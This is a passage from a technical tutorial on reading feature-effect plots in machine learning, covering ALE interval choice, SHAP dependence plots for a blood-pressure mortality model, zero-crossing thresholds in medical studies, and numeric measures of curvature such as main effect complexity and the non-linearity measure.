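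*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the noise with Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, in which X₂ raises the outcome by 5 per unit for half of the rows and lowers it by 5 for the rest. The paper uses 100 rows and 20 intervals, so each interval has about five rows. The average slope should be zero, but the mean of five slopes of +5 or −5 is typically off by about 2, and the errors add up along the curve.

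Their method, RHALE, chooses the intervals automatically. It computes the model's slope at each row, then divides the range so that the slopes within each interval are as similar as possible. For intervals with many rows, it reduces the measured variation in slopes by up to 20%, which favors wide intervals when they are nearly as good. Each interval must also contain a minimum number of rows, typically a twentieth of the data. For X₂, the best choice was one interval for the whole range.

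In a second test, the true effect was hump-shaped on the left half of the range and flat on the right half. With 60 rows, five equal intervals were too coarse to capture the hump, and 50 gave estimates that were too noisy. RHALE used six intervals for the hump and one for the flat half. The PDP showed a wave on the flat half because the plotted feature was almost identical to another feature.

RHALE also plots the spread of the slopes around their average. For X₂ the average slope is 0 and the standard deviation is 5, which reveals the two opposing groups. The spread also depends on the choice of intervals. If a single interval covers the parabola x² between −1 and 1, the slopes range from −2 to 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.15, although every row has the same curve. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that this kind of error always inflates the spread, so their method looks for intervals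 in which the average slope hardly changes.

The spread can also miss an effect. X₃ decides whether X₂ raises or lowers the outcome, but RHALE gives X₃ an average effect of zero with no spread, and Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that X₃ is not related to the output. Yet the ICE curves showed earlier that when X₂ is 1, moving X₃ past zero changes the prediction by 10. The slopes don't capture this change because the model is flat in X₃ on both sides of the jump and no row lies exactly on it. Differences between the predictions at interval edges would capture it, because in the interval that contains zero they would range from −10 to 10, with an average of about zero but a large spread.

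### How much of the curve is noise

An ALE curve comes from a limited number of rows and from one trained model, and a different sample could change both. Bootstrapping estimates this uncertainty by drawing many new data sets of the same size from the original rows, with repeats, and computing the curve for each. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, explains that the interval edges are quantiles of the data, so every new sample would have different edges and we couldn't combine the curves. Fixing the edges using the full data set solves this problem.

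Most software that bootstraps confidence bands for accumulated local effects keeps the model fixed and resamples only the rows used for the plot, so the band doesn't account for the chance that a model trained on other rows would have learned a different curve. Okoli proposes bootstrapping the model as well, mainly for data sets too small to set aside a test set, which probably include most with fewer than 2,000 rows. This takes far more computation because it requires training a new model for each sample. If a dip in the curve disappears in many of the retrained models, it is weak evidence of a real U-shaped effect, even when the band from resampling the rows alone is narrow.

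*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that come from the model from errors in estimating its curve. In its simulations with several kinds of model, ALE plots were particularly sensitive to sample size. Each point on a PDP uses all the rows, whereas each step of an ALE curve uses only the rows in one interval. With 200 rows and 100 intervals, each step uses two rows on average.

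Practitioners have long disagreed about whether to draw these plots from the training data or from held-out data. In the simulations, using the training rows added negligible bias, and having more rows mattered more, although held-out rows should in theory be less biased. Averaging curves from several models in cross-validation also helped, especially when the models overfitted.

Many analysts still choose the number of intervals by hand. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 quantile intervals for the ALE plot of every continuous feature, so each interval covers about 5% of the rows. If risk falls and rises again within the top 5%, the plot shows only the net change across that last interval. Redrawing the curve with more intervals is therefore a useful check before concluding that an effect levels off.

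## Blood pressure, death risk and SHAP dependence plots

PDPs and ALE plots show averages over rows. Each row has its own SHAP value for a feature, so a plot with one dot per row shows both the general shape of an effect and how far individual rows stray from it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced these SHAP dependence plots and tried them on a model of death risk.

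### Twenty years of survival

The data come from the first NHANES, the US health survey in which Fryer and colleagues looked at blood pressure. Lundberg and colleagues kept the 9,932 people who had basic blood test results and were traced for up to 20 years in a follow-up study. Their model has 14 features and 7,000 boosted trees with a depth of three. They chose these settings on an 80/20 split and then trained the final model on everyone, so the plots show the data it was trained on.

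The model of death risk is a Cox model, a standard tool for survival data. It outputs the logarithm of a person's hazard (their death rate at a given moment) relative to a baseline, so a SHAP value of 0.4 for blood pressure multiplies the estimated death rate by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

The researchers ranked the features by total absolute SHAP value, which gives the same order as the mean absolute value, and age came first. The ranking doesn't show that systolic blood pressure matters a lot for only a minority of people, those with high pressure. Suppose one person in ten has a SHAP value of +0.45 and the other nine have −0.05. The mean absolute value is 0.09, the same as for a feature that gives half the people +0.09 and the other half −0.09.

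A SHAP summary plot has one line per feature and one dot per person, placed at that person's SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. For blood pressure, most dots sit near zero, and a long tail of people with high blood pressure extends to the right. Several other measurements also have a tail only on the right, which Lundberg and colleagues take to mean that extreme values can raise the predicted risk a lot but can't lower it much. A feature with a U-shaped effect would have both low and high values in its right-hand tail.

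### The same pressure, different risks

The SHAP dependence plot spreads one of these lines out. Each dot is again a person, with their blood pressure on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. The dots rise with pressure, but people with the same pressure have different SHAP values. Colouring the dots by age shows that high pressure adds more to the predicted risk of younger people. The researchers suggest that high pressure is less surprising in old age and may take years to cause fatal complications.

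A later paper by the same group, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), repeats the analysis with 14,407 people and 79 features. In its model, risk starts to climb between 120 and 140 mmHg. Among people with a pressure of 180 mmHg, the SHAP value ranges from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the same reading multiplies the estimated death rate by about 1.2 for some and 1.8 for others. The model's PDP shows a similar rise, but as a single line without this spread.

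The paper also describes a kidney disease model that uses 333 features of 3,939 patients to predict whether their kidneys will fail within four years. Risk again curves upwards as blood pressure rises. In this model, the spread of SHAP values at a given pressure partly follows blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly.

ICE curves would also reveal such differences, and they can be easier to read. Palar and colleagues found that SHAP plots for a model of aircraft wing sections showed roughly the same trends as the PDP and ICE plots. But where the SHAP dots were widely scattered, they found it hard to tell from the colours how two features interacted.

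### Half of every interaction

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, explain why attributions trace out an effect when we plot them. They split the model into main effects and interactions, as in the functional decomposition described earlier, and prove that

SHAP value of x₁ = main effect of x₁ + ½ · (its two-way interactions) + ⅓ · (its three-way interactions) + …

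The formula holds for interventional SHAP, which fills in absent features from other rows. The PDP is the main effect plus the average prediction, so without interactions the SHAP dependence plot is the PDP minus that average. Interactions scatter the dots around this curve. Trees of depth three can combine at most three features, so for the 2018 model the formula would end with the one-third shares of three-way interactions.

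Take f = x₁² + x₁x₂, where both features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The average prediction is 1/3. Averaging over x₂ removes the product, so the PDP of x₁ is the clean parabola x₁² and the main effect is x₁² − 1/3. The interaction is x₁x₂, and each feature receives half of it:

SHAP value of x₁ = x₁² − 1/3 + x₁x₂/2

| x₁ | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
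| −0.5 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

The middle column is the PDP minus its average. The dots form a U-shaped band that is thin at the bottom and widens towards both ends, where it is one unit tall.

Colouring the dots by x₂ would reveal the interaction, but the turning points would still be in the wrong places. The dots with x₂ = 1 follow a parabola that is lowest at x₁ = −0.25, whereas the prediction for a row with x₂ = 1 is x₁² + x₁, which is lowest at x₁ = −0.5. The plot shows only half of the shift because SHAP assigns the other half of the interaction to x₂.

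Lundberg and colleagues propose SHAP interaction values to undo this mixing. These give every pair of features a score, and subtracting a feature's pair scores from its SHAP value leaves the main effect. In the NHANES model, the main effect of blood pressure has very little vertical spread, and the interaction between blood pressure and age accounts for most of the spread in the original plot.

### What the scatter leaves out

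We can't judge the strength of an interaction from the height of the scatter in a SHAP dependence plot. In the example, the interaction accounts for 56% of the variance of the predictions, but only 24% of the variance of the SHAP values for x₁. SHAP splits the interaction equally between x₁ and x₂, so each feature's plot shows half of it, and halving the interaction divides its variance by four.

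*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), by Bordt and von Luxburg, shows that a single SHAP value isn't enough to tell whether it comes from a main effect or from interactions. The two can cancel each other out. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. For a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero.

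Additive models have no interactions between features, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP values for these models follow each feature's curve however strongly the features depend on each other. When they trained an additive model on US census data and computed SHAP values with the standard sampling software, the plotted values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. For a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar rows, the ordinary SHAP values for age were widely scattered. The scatter shrank as they separated out interactions between two features and then between up to four, and it vanished only when they had separated out all interactions.

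Some scatter comes from the calculation, because SHAP values are usually estimated from a limited number of rows. Bordt and von Luxburg found that small samples can make a complicated interaction look like simple effects that don't exist.

The scale of the prediction also affects how much scatter a dependence plot shows. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove that a Cox model with no interactions in the log-hazard has interactions once we convert its output to death rates or survival probabilities. If high blood pressure adds 0.4 to everybody's log-hazard, a person with a relative death rate of 1 goes up to about 1.5, and one with a rate of 4 goes up to about 6. A dependence plot for blood pressure would therefore show scatter if it used death rates, but not if it used log-hazards.

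### A rising plot and a falling prediction

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. The patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while patients aged 53 have values around zero. The doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older.

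A feature's SHAP values can rise with the feature even when increasing it lowers the prediction. For one patient, Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP values for age of the 50 most similar patients, and these rose with age. When they increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

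The same thing happens in f = x₁² + x₁x₂. For a row with x₂ = −1, raising x₁ from 0.25 to 0.5 raises its SHAP value from −0.40 to −0.33, but the SHAP value of x₂ falls from −0.125 to −0.25 and the prediction drops from −0.19 to −0.25.

Günther and colleagues suggest measuring how much a feature's SHAP values vary among rows with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for each of d features, an additive model can imitate the black box with an average squared error of at most d²ε. In the example, the variance is 1/36 for both features, so the bound is 4/36, or 0.11, which is exactly the error from dropping the product x₁x₂. The variance of the predictions is only 0.2, so an additive model would describe the black box poorly.

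They also draw an envelope around the dots. For every patient in a small neighbourhood, they vary the age, record how the prediction changes, and mark the largest and smallest changes. The dependence plot is a fair guide to what happens to the prediction when a patient's age changes only if the envelope is narrow. The envelope takes about as many predictions to compute as an ICE plot for the same patients, and it is more directly relevant to the doctor's question than the SHAP values are.

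### Three kinds of SHAP value

When features are correlated, the scatter also depends on whether the software fills in absent features from any row (interventional SHAP) or only from similar rows (conditional or observational SHAP). Langbein and colleagues note that the two methods give the same values if the features are independent.

With correlated features, conditional SHAP can produce scatter without any interaction. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of ρ. The interventional SHAP value of x₁ is x₁, a straight line. The conditional one is

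x₁ + ρ(x₁ − x₂)/2

When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of ρ = 0.9 and x₁ = 1, the conditional SHAP value of x₁ is 1.23 if x₂ is 0.5 and 0.78 if x₂ is 1.5. An analyst who reads vertical spread as interaction would wrongly infer an interaction, because the model is purely additive.

Tree SHAP, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, is a third version. It estimates the prediction without a feature using Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence, so it has the same fault. The two trees described earlier make identical predictions from z, but the second first splits needlessly on the sign of x. Here are the SHAP values of x for any row with a negative x.

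| Version | Tree that splits only on z | Tree that splits on x first |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Tree SHAP (2018) | 0 | −1.25 |

For positive x, the −1.25 becomes +1.25. The dependence plot for the second tree therefore has a step at zero, although x never changes a prediction. The popular Python package for SHAP uses this third version for tree models by default, but computes interventional values if the user supplies a background data set.

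Interventional SHAP also has a weakness, because it makes the model extrapolate. Hiabu and colleagues point out that two models can agree on all realistic inputs and still have different SHAP values, and that others have exploited this to hide a model's reliance on a protected feature such as race. Interventional values are still the better choice for finding out what a model does with a feature, because a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero.

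The dots at least show where the data lie, which a PDP shows only through marks on its axis. They often become more scattered towards the ends of a feature's range, where the model has seen few examples. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of unwanted background light in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, reports this scatter in its own plots. It shades a band covering 90% of the spread, smoothed along the feature, which helps to distinguish a real bend from a few stray points.

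### Is low blood pressure dangerous?

In the 2018 model, large SHAP values for blood pressure occur only among people with high readings. The model therefore treats low pressure as more or less harmless, but doctors have argued for decades about whether it is. Many observational studies have found a J-shaped curve, in which death rates also rise at the lowest pressures. Some cardiologists take this as a warning against lowering pressure too far. Others reply that heart failure, cancer and frailty reduce blood pressure before causing death, so a low reading can be a symptom of the illness. In 2002, the Prospective Studies Collaboration pooled 61 studies covering a million adults in total, none with known vascular disease, and found that deaths from vascular disease fell steadily with pressure down to at least 115 mmHg.

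Randomised trials avoid the problem of illness because chance decides whose pressure is lowered further. The SPRINT trial gave 9,361 Americans with a raised risk of heart disease, but without diabetes, a target below either 120 or 140 mmHg. Its organisers stopped it early, in 2015, after about three years. The death rate was 27% lower in the group with the lower target, although fainting, dangerously low pressure and acute kidney injury were more common. An earlier trial, ACCORD, compared the same targets in people with diabetes and found no significant reduction in its main outcome of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

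SPRINT's results are consistent with a risk curve that already rises between 120 and 140 mmHg. They provide little evidence about pressures far below 120, since the lower group averaged about 121. SPRINT also tested treatment, while the NHANES model compares people who happened to have different pressures, so neither the trial nor the model can confirm the flat left side of the model's curve.

The direction of the effect can also differ between groups of patients. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Epicardial Coronary Artery Spasm* studies people whose coronary arteries are not blocked. It combines PDPs with clinical knowledge to set its cut-offs, and counts a systolic pressure below 130 mmHg as a risk factor for coronary spasm.

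### Thresholds read off the dots

Several medical studies from 2026 go further and read exact numbers off SHAP dependence plots. In *Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the SHAP values of each important feature and looked for where it crosses zero. They interpret this crossing point as a potential risk threshold, beyond which the feature has a qualitatively different or stronger effect.

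A SHAP dependence plot can cross zero at a point where the effect of blood pressure doesn't change. In a linear model with independent features, the plot crosses zero at the feature's average, and the slope is the same on both sides. If the average pressure is 130 in one hospital and 150 in another, reading the crossing as a threshold would give 130 in the first and 150 in the second for the same model.

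This also weakens the common argument that a cut-off is real because two models agree on it. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* reports similar cut-offs from a random forest and XGBoost, such as an age of 78 to 80 and a haemoglobin level of 11 g/dL. Two models trained on the same patients have the same averages, so their crossings would often agree even if neither had learned a threshold.

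Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Interpretable Biological Age Estimation Using CatBoost and SHAP*, used a formula instead of judging by eye. They trained boosted trees to estimate the ages of 24,983 adults from 44 features in more recent NHANES surveys. For each feature, they averaged the feature's value among the 5% of people whose SHAP values for it were closest to zero. The averages were 13.4 mg/dL for blood urea nitrogen and 96.2 mg/dL for glucose.

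The formula is easy to repeat, but it fails for U-shaped effects. For the parabola x² between −1 and 1, the SHAP values cross zero at −0.58 and 0.58. The people whose SHAP values are closest to zero are split between these two points, so the formula returns a crossing of 0, which is the bottom of the U and has the most negative SHAP value. *An interpretable multimodal model for early prediction of delayed hematoma progression*, a study of brain injuries, includes a feature that raises the predicted risk below 64 and above 72. A single averaged crossing could fall between those values, where the feature does not raise the predicted risk.

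Sun and colleagues report SHAP values for triglycerides from −9.1 to −1.4 years among the lowest 5%, and from −1.7 to 4.2 years among the highest 5%. These ranges overlap, which can't happen if they formed the groups as they describe.

Even a correct zero crossing describes the average and may not hold for an individual. In f = x₁² + x₁x₂, the average SHAP curve for x₁ crosses zero at 0.58, but a row with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 already has a SHAP value of 0.17 for x₁. *Evaluating non-linear thresholds and synergistic interactions*, a study of agitation after anaesthesia, reports a crossing at about 12 on an insomnia scale. It describes the plot as showing how risk changes while the other features stay constant, which is true of an ICE curve but not of a SHAP dependence plot.

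Most of these papers add a warning. Sun and colleagues say their values are not treatment thresholds, and the brain injury study describes its own as hypothesis-generating. The position of a bend or a lowest point is more reliable than the point where the curve crosses zero, because subtracting a different average moves the whole curve up or down but leaves its turns at the same feature values. For blood pressure, the start of the climb between 120 and 140 mmHg is one such bend. To find out whether the curve turns at the same place for a particular patient, we would still have to change that patient's blood pressure in the model and see what it predicts.

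## Curvature measured on wine quality and house size

Judging curves by eye works for a handful of plots, but comparing hundreds of features or models requires numbers that software can sort. We can compute several such numbers from predictions alone. Most of them reduce the shape of a PDP or ALE curve to a single value.

### Simple numbers for a curve

The easiest measure of curvature to compute is the R² of a straight line fitted to the points of the curve. For the parabola x² between −1 and 1, the best line is flat and the R² is 0. For the right half alone, from 0 to 1, it is 0.94, because a gentle bend stays close to a line. A low R² doesn't always mean a strong bend, since a line also fits poorly to the tiny wiggles in the curve of a feature that the model barely uses. We therefore also need to measure the size of the effect.

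The standard deviation of a PDP's heights, mentioned earlier as an importance score, measures how much the curve varies. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) uses it for numeric features. For categorical features, the paper uses a quarter of the distance between the lowest and highest heights, which roughly estimates the standard deviation. In a linear model whose features are independent and spread evenly over the same range, a feature's score is proportional to the size of its coefficient. With an outcome of 1 + 3X₁ − 5X₂ plus a little noise, the two features scored 0.90 and 1.48, a ratio of 1.65, which is close to the true 5/3.

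Greenwell and colleagues also trained boosted trees on house sales in Ames, Iowa. Their score ranked the features much as the trees' built-in importance measure did, with overall quality, neighbourhood and living area at the top. The PDP for living area rises and then levels off, but a straight line with the same spread would get the same score. They see it as an advantage that their method requires the analyst to draw every PDP, and they recommend studying the plots alongside the scores.

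We can detect a U by walking along the grid and counting how often the curve switches between rising and falling. A U or an inverted U has one reversal, while straight, saturating and threshold effects have none. Small wiggles inflate the count. For example, a curve with heights 5, 3, 2, 2.1, 2, 3 and 5 is clearly a U, but it reverses three times. If we count a reversal only when the curve has moved back by at least 0.2 from its last peak or trough, one remains. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, and a high one would miss a shallow turn such as the slight drop in bicycle rentals around 30 °C.

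Second differences along the grid show where a curve bends and in which direction. The parabola has heights 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1 at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and all three second differences are 0.5. The saturating curve from earlier, which equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards, has heights 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 at five evenly spaced points from 0 to 2. Its second differences are 0, −0.5 and 0, so the whole bend is at x = 1.

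Second differences are the most sensitive of these numbers to noise. If the heights have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ, the error in the second difference has a standard deviation of √6·σ, or about 2.4σ. A finer grid shrinks the second difference but not its error, which makes the bend harder to detect.

### Counting straight segments

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, count how many numbers it takes to describe a curve. They compute this main effect complexity from each feature's ALE curve:

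1. Fit a straight line to the curve and compute the R².
2. If it is below 0.95, cut the range in two at the point that gives the best fit, with a separate line on each side.
3. Add further cuts one at a time, leaving the earlier ones in place, until the R² reaches 0.95 or the number of segments reaches a set maximum.
4. Set slopes to zero, one after another, as long as the R² stays at 0.95 or above.
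5. Add up the intercepts and the remaining slopes, and subtract 1 for the first intercept.

A model's complexity is the average complexity of its feature effects, weighted by the variance of each ALE curve so that features with large effects count more.

A straight line has a complexity of 1. For the parabola between −1 and 1, with data spread evenly, the first cut falls at 0. The two segments have slopes of −1 and 1 and an R² of 0.9375, just short of the target. A second cut at 0.5 raises R² to 0.967. The slope of the segment from 0 to 0.5 can then be set to zero, because R² only drops to 0.952. That leaves three intercepts and two slopes, and the complexity is 4 because one intercept isn't counted.

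The user chooses the permitted error. Molnar and colleagues found that values between 0.01 and 0.1 give fits that look reasonable, and they used 0.05. The parabola has a complexity of 3 with a permitted error of 0.1 and 7 with 0.01, so complexities are comparable only if they were measured with the same permitted error.

An average marginal effect can be zero for a U-shaped effect, so Molnar and colleagues suggest reporting the coefficients of the segments instead. These coefficients are a by-product of measuring complexity and are more informative than the complexity count. The parabola's slopes of −1 and 1 show that it is U-shaped, which can't be inferred from its complexity of 3 or 4.

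Curves describe a model well only if the model is close to additive. Molnar and colleagues therefore add a measure of interaction strength, where f₀ is the average prediction and both sums run over the rows:

interaction strength = Σ [f − (f₀ + all the ALE curves)]² / Σ (f − f₀)²

It equals 1 minus the R² we get when we predict the model's output with the sum of the curves. For the function x₁² + x₁x₂ from the SHAP example, it is 0.56, the product's share of the variance. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) explains that when features are independent, this is exactly the share that no additive description could capture.

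Low complexity is not very informative when interaction strength is high. For example, for x₁x₂ with independent features centred on zero, both ALE curves are flat even though the interaction strength is 1.

### Twenty-seven models of wine quality

Molnar and colleagues used these measures to choose a model that predicts the quality of 4,870 white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from properties such as alcohol and residual sugar. An automated search tried six kinds of model with many settings over 500 rounds. The goals were low average error in cross-validation, few features, low complexity and low interaction strength.

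No single model is best on all four goals, so the search returned 27 Pareto-optimal models. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model in the search does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Their errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.63 quality points, their complexity from 1 to 9 and their interaction strength from 0 to 0.71. Molnar and colleagues show four of the 27 in detail.

| Model | Average error | Complexity | Interaction strength | Features |
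|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, up to 8 splits deep | 0.41 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Boosted trees, up to 3 splits deep | 0.52 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |

The support vector machine is in effect a linear regression, so one number per feature describes it completely, but it is 0.17 points less accurate than the best model. The shallower boosted trees have curves at least as complicated as those of the deeper ones, but their error is 0.11 points higher. This suggests that most of the best model's advantage comes from interactions, and less of it from bends in single features. These interactions also make the best model's ALE curves the least trustworthy of the four, since the curves leave out 64% of the variance in its predictions.

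A simpler model is sometimes just as accurate. On data about the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, a support vector machine and a random forest had the same squared error of 4.6. The support vector machine had a complexity of 1 and an interaction strength of 0.12, against 1.7 and 0.30 for the forest, and Molnar and colleagues would lean towards it for that reason. A forest trained on daily bicycle rentals had an interaction strength of only 0.06. Interactions would be stronger for the hourly rentals, where scikit-learn's boosted trees lost more than a third of their R² without them.

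### One row and one step

The measures so far describe average curves. Scholbeck and colleagues measure curvature for one row of data and one step in a feature. Their measure accompanies the forward marginal effect, which is the exact change in a prediction when a feature moves by a chosen amount. That effect depends only on the predictions at the two ends of the step, so the same value is possible whether the path between them is a line, a hump or a jump.

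Their non-linearity measure compares the path with the secant, the straight line through the two end points:

measure = 1 − (average squared gap between prediction and secant) / (average squared gap between prediction and its own mean along the step)

A value of 1 means the path is straight. A value of 0 means the secant describes the path no better than a constant would, and negative values, which have no lower limit, mean it does worse.

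For x² over the step from 0 to 1, the secant is the line x. The average of (x − x²)² is 1/30 and the variance of x² is 4/45. Their ratio is 0.375, so the measure is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. For the step from −1 to 1, the forward effect is 0, so the secant is a flat line at height 1. The average squared gap is 8/15, six times the variance, so the measure is 1 − 6 = −5.

In the journal version of the paper, Scholbeck et al. (2024) give a medical example. If adding ten years to a patient's age raises their diabetes risk by 5%, the measure indicates how safe it is to assume that five years would add 2.5%. They treat values of 0.9 and above as approximately linear, and use this threshold to find how far a feature can move from its current value before the linear interpretation fails. For the parabola at x = 0.8, x can rise to 1, the edge of the data, or fall to about 0.26. At x = 0, no step meets the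 threshold, because the measure is 0.625 for steps of any length.

An effect can be nearly linear over one step and still curve over the whole range. Greenwell and colleagues quote the equation that Harrison and Rubinfeld fitted to the Boston data in 1978. It adds 0.0063 times the squared number of rooms to the logarithm of the home value, so going from five rooms to six raises the value by about 7%, and going from seven to eight raises it by about 10%. But the non-linearity measure of the step from six to seven, on the log scale, is 0.998.

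### Cool days, warm days and strong wines

Averages over subgroups can reveal a turn that the overall average hides. In *fmeffects*, a paper on the software for these methods, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) train a random forest on daily bicycle rentals and raise each day's temperature by 5 °C. They leave out 48 of the 731 days because the new temperature would fall outside the range of the data. The forest predicts 307 more rentals on average, but 2,699 more for one day at 8 °C.

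A decision tree then split the days once, at about 16 °C, to make the effects within each group as similar as possible. On cooler days, an extra 5 °C adds 728 rentals on average, and on warmer days it removes 196. A gain followed by a loss indicates an inverted U, or a plateau with a drop at the end, and the split shows roughly where the effect changes. The standard deviation of the effects fell from 611 over all days to 437 and 355 within the two groups, so the effects still vary a lot in each.

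The method also works for several features at once, where curves are hard to draw. If each day is 5 °C warmer and its humidity 10 percentage points lower, predicted rentals rise by 414 on average. The separate effects, 307 and 108, add up to almost the same figure. The average non-linearity measure for the joint step is 0.36, so on most days half the change in weather would not bring half the extra predicted rentals.

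Scholbeck et al. repeat the exercise with a support vector machine trained on 4,898 Portuguese white wines. When pH is raised by 0.3, the average change in predicted quality is about 0. Splitting the wines once by alcohol content gives an increase of 0.12 for wines up to 11.4% alcohol and a decrease of 0.39 for stronger ones. They repeated the split on 500 random subsets of the data and got the same one every time, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual wines. Real tasters might not share the model's pattern, and in Goldstein and colleagues' line-up the evidence for an interaction involving pH was only modest.

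### Step size, noise and tree models

The non-linearity measure is a ratio without units, so we can compare it between prices and probabilities. But it doesn't distinguish a large bend from a trivial one. The parabola changes by only 0.01 between −0.1 and 0.1, yet the measure is −5, the same as for the whole U. We therefore need the size of the change to interpret it.

Step length matters just as much. For the saturating curve, the measure is 0.2 for a step from 0 to 2 and −0.78 for a step from 0 to 3, because the longer step includes more of the plateau. In medicine, Scholbeck et al. would choose a step that suits the question. One kilogram is a natural unit of body weight, but five kilograms may be the smallest change that matters to a patient. If there is no natural step, they suggest one standard deviation of the feature.

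Every measure describes the fitted model, including its mistakes. Scholbeck et al. simulated an outcome that is a straight line for negative x and a wave for positive x. When they added noise and trained a support vector machine, the model's curve also bent slightly in the straight half, and the non-linearity measure picked up these bends. Heiß and colleagues separate this kind of error into bias, which a model type produces consistently, and variance between training runs. Retraining the model a few times and recomputing the score would reveal the variance but not the bias.

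Tree models are a problem for the non-linearity measure because their predictions are constant between splits. If a step crosses no split, both averages in the measure are zero and the ratio is undefined. If it crosses one split, the measure is 0.67 when the split is halfway along the step and −1.70 when it is a tenth of the way along, although the forward effect is the same. Five evenly spaced jumps of equal size give 0.96. The measure is therefore more informative for large forests, whose many small jumps approximate a smooth curve, than for single trees. Even so, jumps may partly explain the low average of 0.36 in the bicycle forest.

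Main effect complexity handles flat pieces better, because the fourth step of the algorithm removes unnecessary slopes, but the results can still look odd. In Molnar and colleagues' comparison, one small tree with at most two levels of splits used a single feature of the abalone data and had a complexity of 3, the value for four flat pieces. A tree of the same depth for the bicycle data had a complexity of 1, like a linear model, because a single jump also needs just one number. Smooth waves can instead come out as too complex. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure uses only linear segments, so a regular daily rhythm takes many of them.

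When interactions make a feature's effect differ between rows, averaging can hide a bend, as in Liu and Hiabu's simulation, where parabolas cancel. The non-linearity measure is computed for each row, so it would detect each of those parabolas. But stretching a curve vertically or flipping it upside down doesn't change the measure, so in that simulation two rows that start at the same x₁ would get the same value even if one has a U and the other an inverted U. The spread of the forward effects would show the difference.

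### Telling a U from a plateau

The table shows four of the measures for six curves. The data are spread evenly over each range, and the non-linearity measure covers one step across the whole range.

| Curve | Straight-line R² | Changes of direction | Main effect complexity | Non-linearity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| √x from 0 to 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Jump in the middle of the range | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
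| x up to 1, then flat, from 0 to 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| x² from −1 to 3 | 0.79 | 1 | 2 | −0.26 |
| x² from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −5 |

The symmetrical parabola in the last row stands out on every measure. The parabola from −1 to 3 is also U-shaped, with its lowest point a quarter of the way along, but it looks much like the saturating curve above it because both have an R² of about 0.8 and a complexity of 2. The segments don't show its initial fall either, because the best single cut is at x = 1 and the fitted line from −1 to 1 is flat. Its non-linearity measure is negative, but so is the saturating curve's if the step runs from 0 to 3.

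Only the number of direction changes reliably separates the two shapes, and only if noise hasn't added any. The smooth form of diminishing returns, √x, is barely detectable. With a permitted error of 0.05, main effect complexity treats it as a straight line.

### Counting features that can turn

Some users, such as banks, accept curved effects but often need each feature to move the prediction in only one direction. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, measure this by the share of features with a non-monotone effect, meaning that raising the feature sometimes increases the prediction and sometimes decreases it.

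This definition covers both U-shaped effects and features that always raise the prediction for some rows and always lower it for others, so the share doesn't distinguish curvature from interaction.

Schneider and colleagues consider the share of non-monotone features hard to estimate from predictions, because a finite number of tests could miss a small reversal. They use the training settings instead. Programs such as XGBoost let the user constrain a feature's effect to only rise or only fall. Every feature the model uses without such a constraint counts as non-monotone, even if its curve only rises. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of features whose effects change direction.

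The EAGGA search procedure looks for models that predict well and have few features, few interactions and few non-monotone features. It puts features into groups and lets them interact only within their group. Features in a group also share one monotonicity constraint, because if the prediction must rise with one feature, letting that feature interact with an unconstrained one removes the guarantee.

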